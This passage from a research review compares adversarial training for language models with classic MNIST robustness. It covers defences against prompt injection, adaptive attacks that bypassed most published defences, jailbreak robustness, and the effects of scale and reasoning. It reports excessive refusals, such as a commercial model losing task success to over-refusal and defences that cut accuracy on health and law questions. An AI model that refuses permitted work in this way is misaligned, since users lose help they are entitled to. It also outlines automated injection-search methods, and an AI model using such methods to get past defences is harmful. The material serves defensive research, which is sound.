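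Multiple-choice questions rarely look like requests a model should refuse, so they are a poor measure of refusals. On MNIST, by contrast, the clean test digits come from the same source as the attacked ones, and a classifier that stops getting difficult digits right immediately loses clean accuracy. The test of only 40 requests has a standard error of about 7.5 points at 65%, which is too small to account for a 35-point fall.

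Another version of WARDEN avoided such refusals on a different model, Zephyr-7B. The trained model answered all 40 harmless requests, and average attack success fell from 86% to zero. That version builds on *MixAT* (2025), which trains on both perturbed embeddings and altered text, and reports that training on either alone generalises less well.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested a range of other kinds of defence and found that most of them also significantly reduced accuracy, particularly on questions about health and law.

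### A defence with no measurable loss

Chen and colleagues trained models against prompt injections by altering text instead of embeddings. For each of about 19,000 training examples, an automated search made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current model. This took 18 hours on 16 processors for Llama-3.1-8B. They then reused the injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The tests used other kinds of attack, and the table shows results for one of them, a search with up to 800 attempts per example. Benchmark scores are averages over six tests of ordinary use.

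| Training | Llama, attack success | Llama, benchmarks | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Earlier defence, fixed injections | 89.1% | 47.3% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial training, earlier loss | 29.2% | 47.1% | 60.9% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, new loss | 12.3% | 47.5% | 13.3% | 89.1% |

The earlier loss kept the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected input, where the original usually obeyed the attacker. The new loss compares the trained model's answer to the injected input with the original model's answer to the clean input. This is much like TRADES, except that in TRADES both answers come from the network being trained, and both the new loss and TRADES can preserve existing mistakes.

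The task probably explains why there was no measurable loss. Each injected input has a clean version with a known good answer, as an attacked digit does. The software also marks which text is untrusted, so the model can learn to ignore any instructions in that text. Harmless and harmful inputs then rarely overlap. The result does not cover cases where the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document.

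Resistance to injections may still lower commercial models' performance on tasks. Chen and colleagues tested models on 60 tasks that require acting on what they read. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Qwen3.6-27B with no defence. The researchers attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals. Opus 5 completed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.5, and the models differ in many other ways.

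### When attackers adapt

The earlier defence in Chen and colleagues' comparison let through only 1.8% of a fixed set of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but 89.1% once the attacker adapted to it. Large gaps like this are common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller average gap across several defences on one model, with the highest attack success rising from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

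The accuracy of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks fell similarly under stronger ℓ2 attacks, but for a different reason. Gradient masking had caused PGD to miss adversarial examples, whereas the fixed tests of language models included no attacks designed against the defence.

One-step training on MNIST is a closer parallel because, in both cases, a model trained on a narrow set of attacks learns to resist only those. The same 2026 paper on task alignment finds adversarial training brittle when its examples cover too few strategies. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that trained models still fail on ordinary rewordings. To address this, they use a second language model to generate more varied prompts, much as Bartoldson and colleagues added generated photographs to their training data.

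Finding the strongest attack is less reliable in text than on images. Automated attacks outperform people on images, but Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also notes that adaptive attacks broke over 50 earlier defences, and predicts fewer such independent re-tests for language models because they are expensive. That may be changing, since Chen and colleagues say that cheaper models bring their 800-attempt test on 80 cases to under $200.

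### Larger models and more computation per answer

On MNIST, wider networks reached a lower loss on attacked training images. Language models only partly follow this pattern. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study of classification tasks, larger models are not consistently more robust without safety training. In adversarial training, larger models need fewer examples but more computation for the same benefit. At every model size tested, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did, though the trend suggests that this could reverse for very large models.

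Chen and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model was no more robust than their 8-billion-parameter one, with attack success rates of 13.3% and 12.3% respectively. The comparison is confounded because the larger model trained on injections optimised against the smaller one.

A language model can also spend more computation on an answer by writing out intermediate reasoning first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two OpenAI models without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when attackers had access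 to it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it does not simply replace adversarial training.

A LeNet-style network does the same amount of computation for every digit, so it has no direct counterpart to a language model's reasoning. Randomised smoothing comes closest, because labelling more noisy copies of an image can prove that the label holds within a larger ℓ2 distance. The resemblance is superficial, because reasoning gives the language model more opportunity to apply its instructions but provides no such guarantee.

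### Have norm-bounded benchmarks helped?

Researchers doubted small-norm benchmarks before current language models existed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that few real security problems limit an attacker to tiny changes, and that the best solutions optimise directly for the chosen norm and don't seem to generalise to other threats. The MNIST results support the second point, at least for ℓ∞ training. The paper also acknowledges that measurable rules made follow-up research easier.

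Rando and colleagues call ℓp robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, but they defend such problems as a way to learn how attacks and defences work. With a fixed perturbation budget and a known label, researchers can compare methods and detect false claims. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field can't make progress on these problems, it has little hope with problems it can't define. They recommend that papers state whether they study a real vulnerability or a controlled problem, because the two need different standards of evidence.

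They also give the opposing view, that researchers always knew norm bounds were a simplification and may have dropped them for language models because they now want to solve the real problem. On this view, artificial limits, such as a fixed number of added words, would make jailbreaks easier to measure but would exclude many of the attacks that matter.

The results so far suggest that bounded problems are better for testing ideas than for ranking defences. The min-max objective, a TRADES-like loss and testing with adaptive attacks all proved useful for language models. But a defence that works on one problem may not work on another. Training on perturbed embeddings made all six of Fu and Wang's models harder to jailbreak, but Chen and colleagues did not find it effective against prompt injections.
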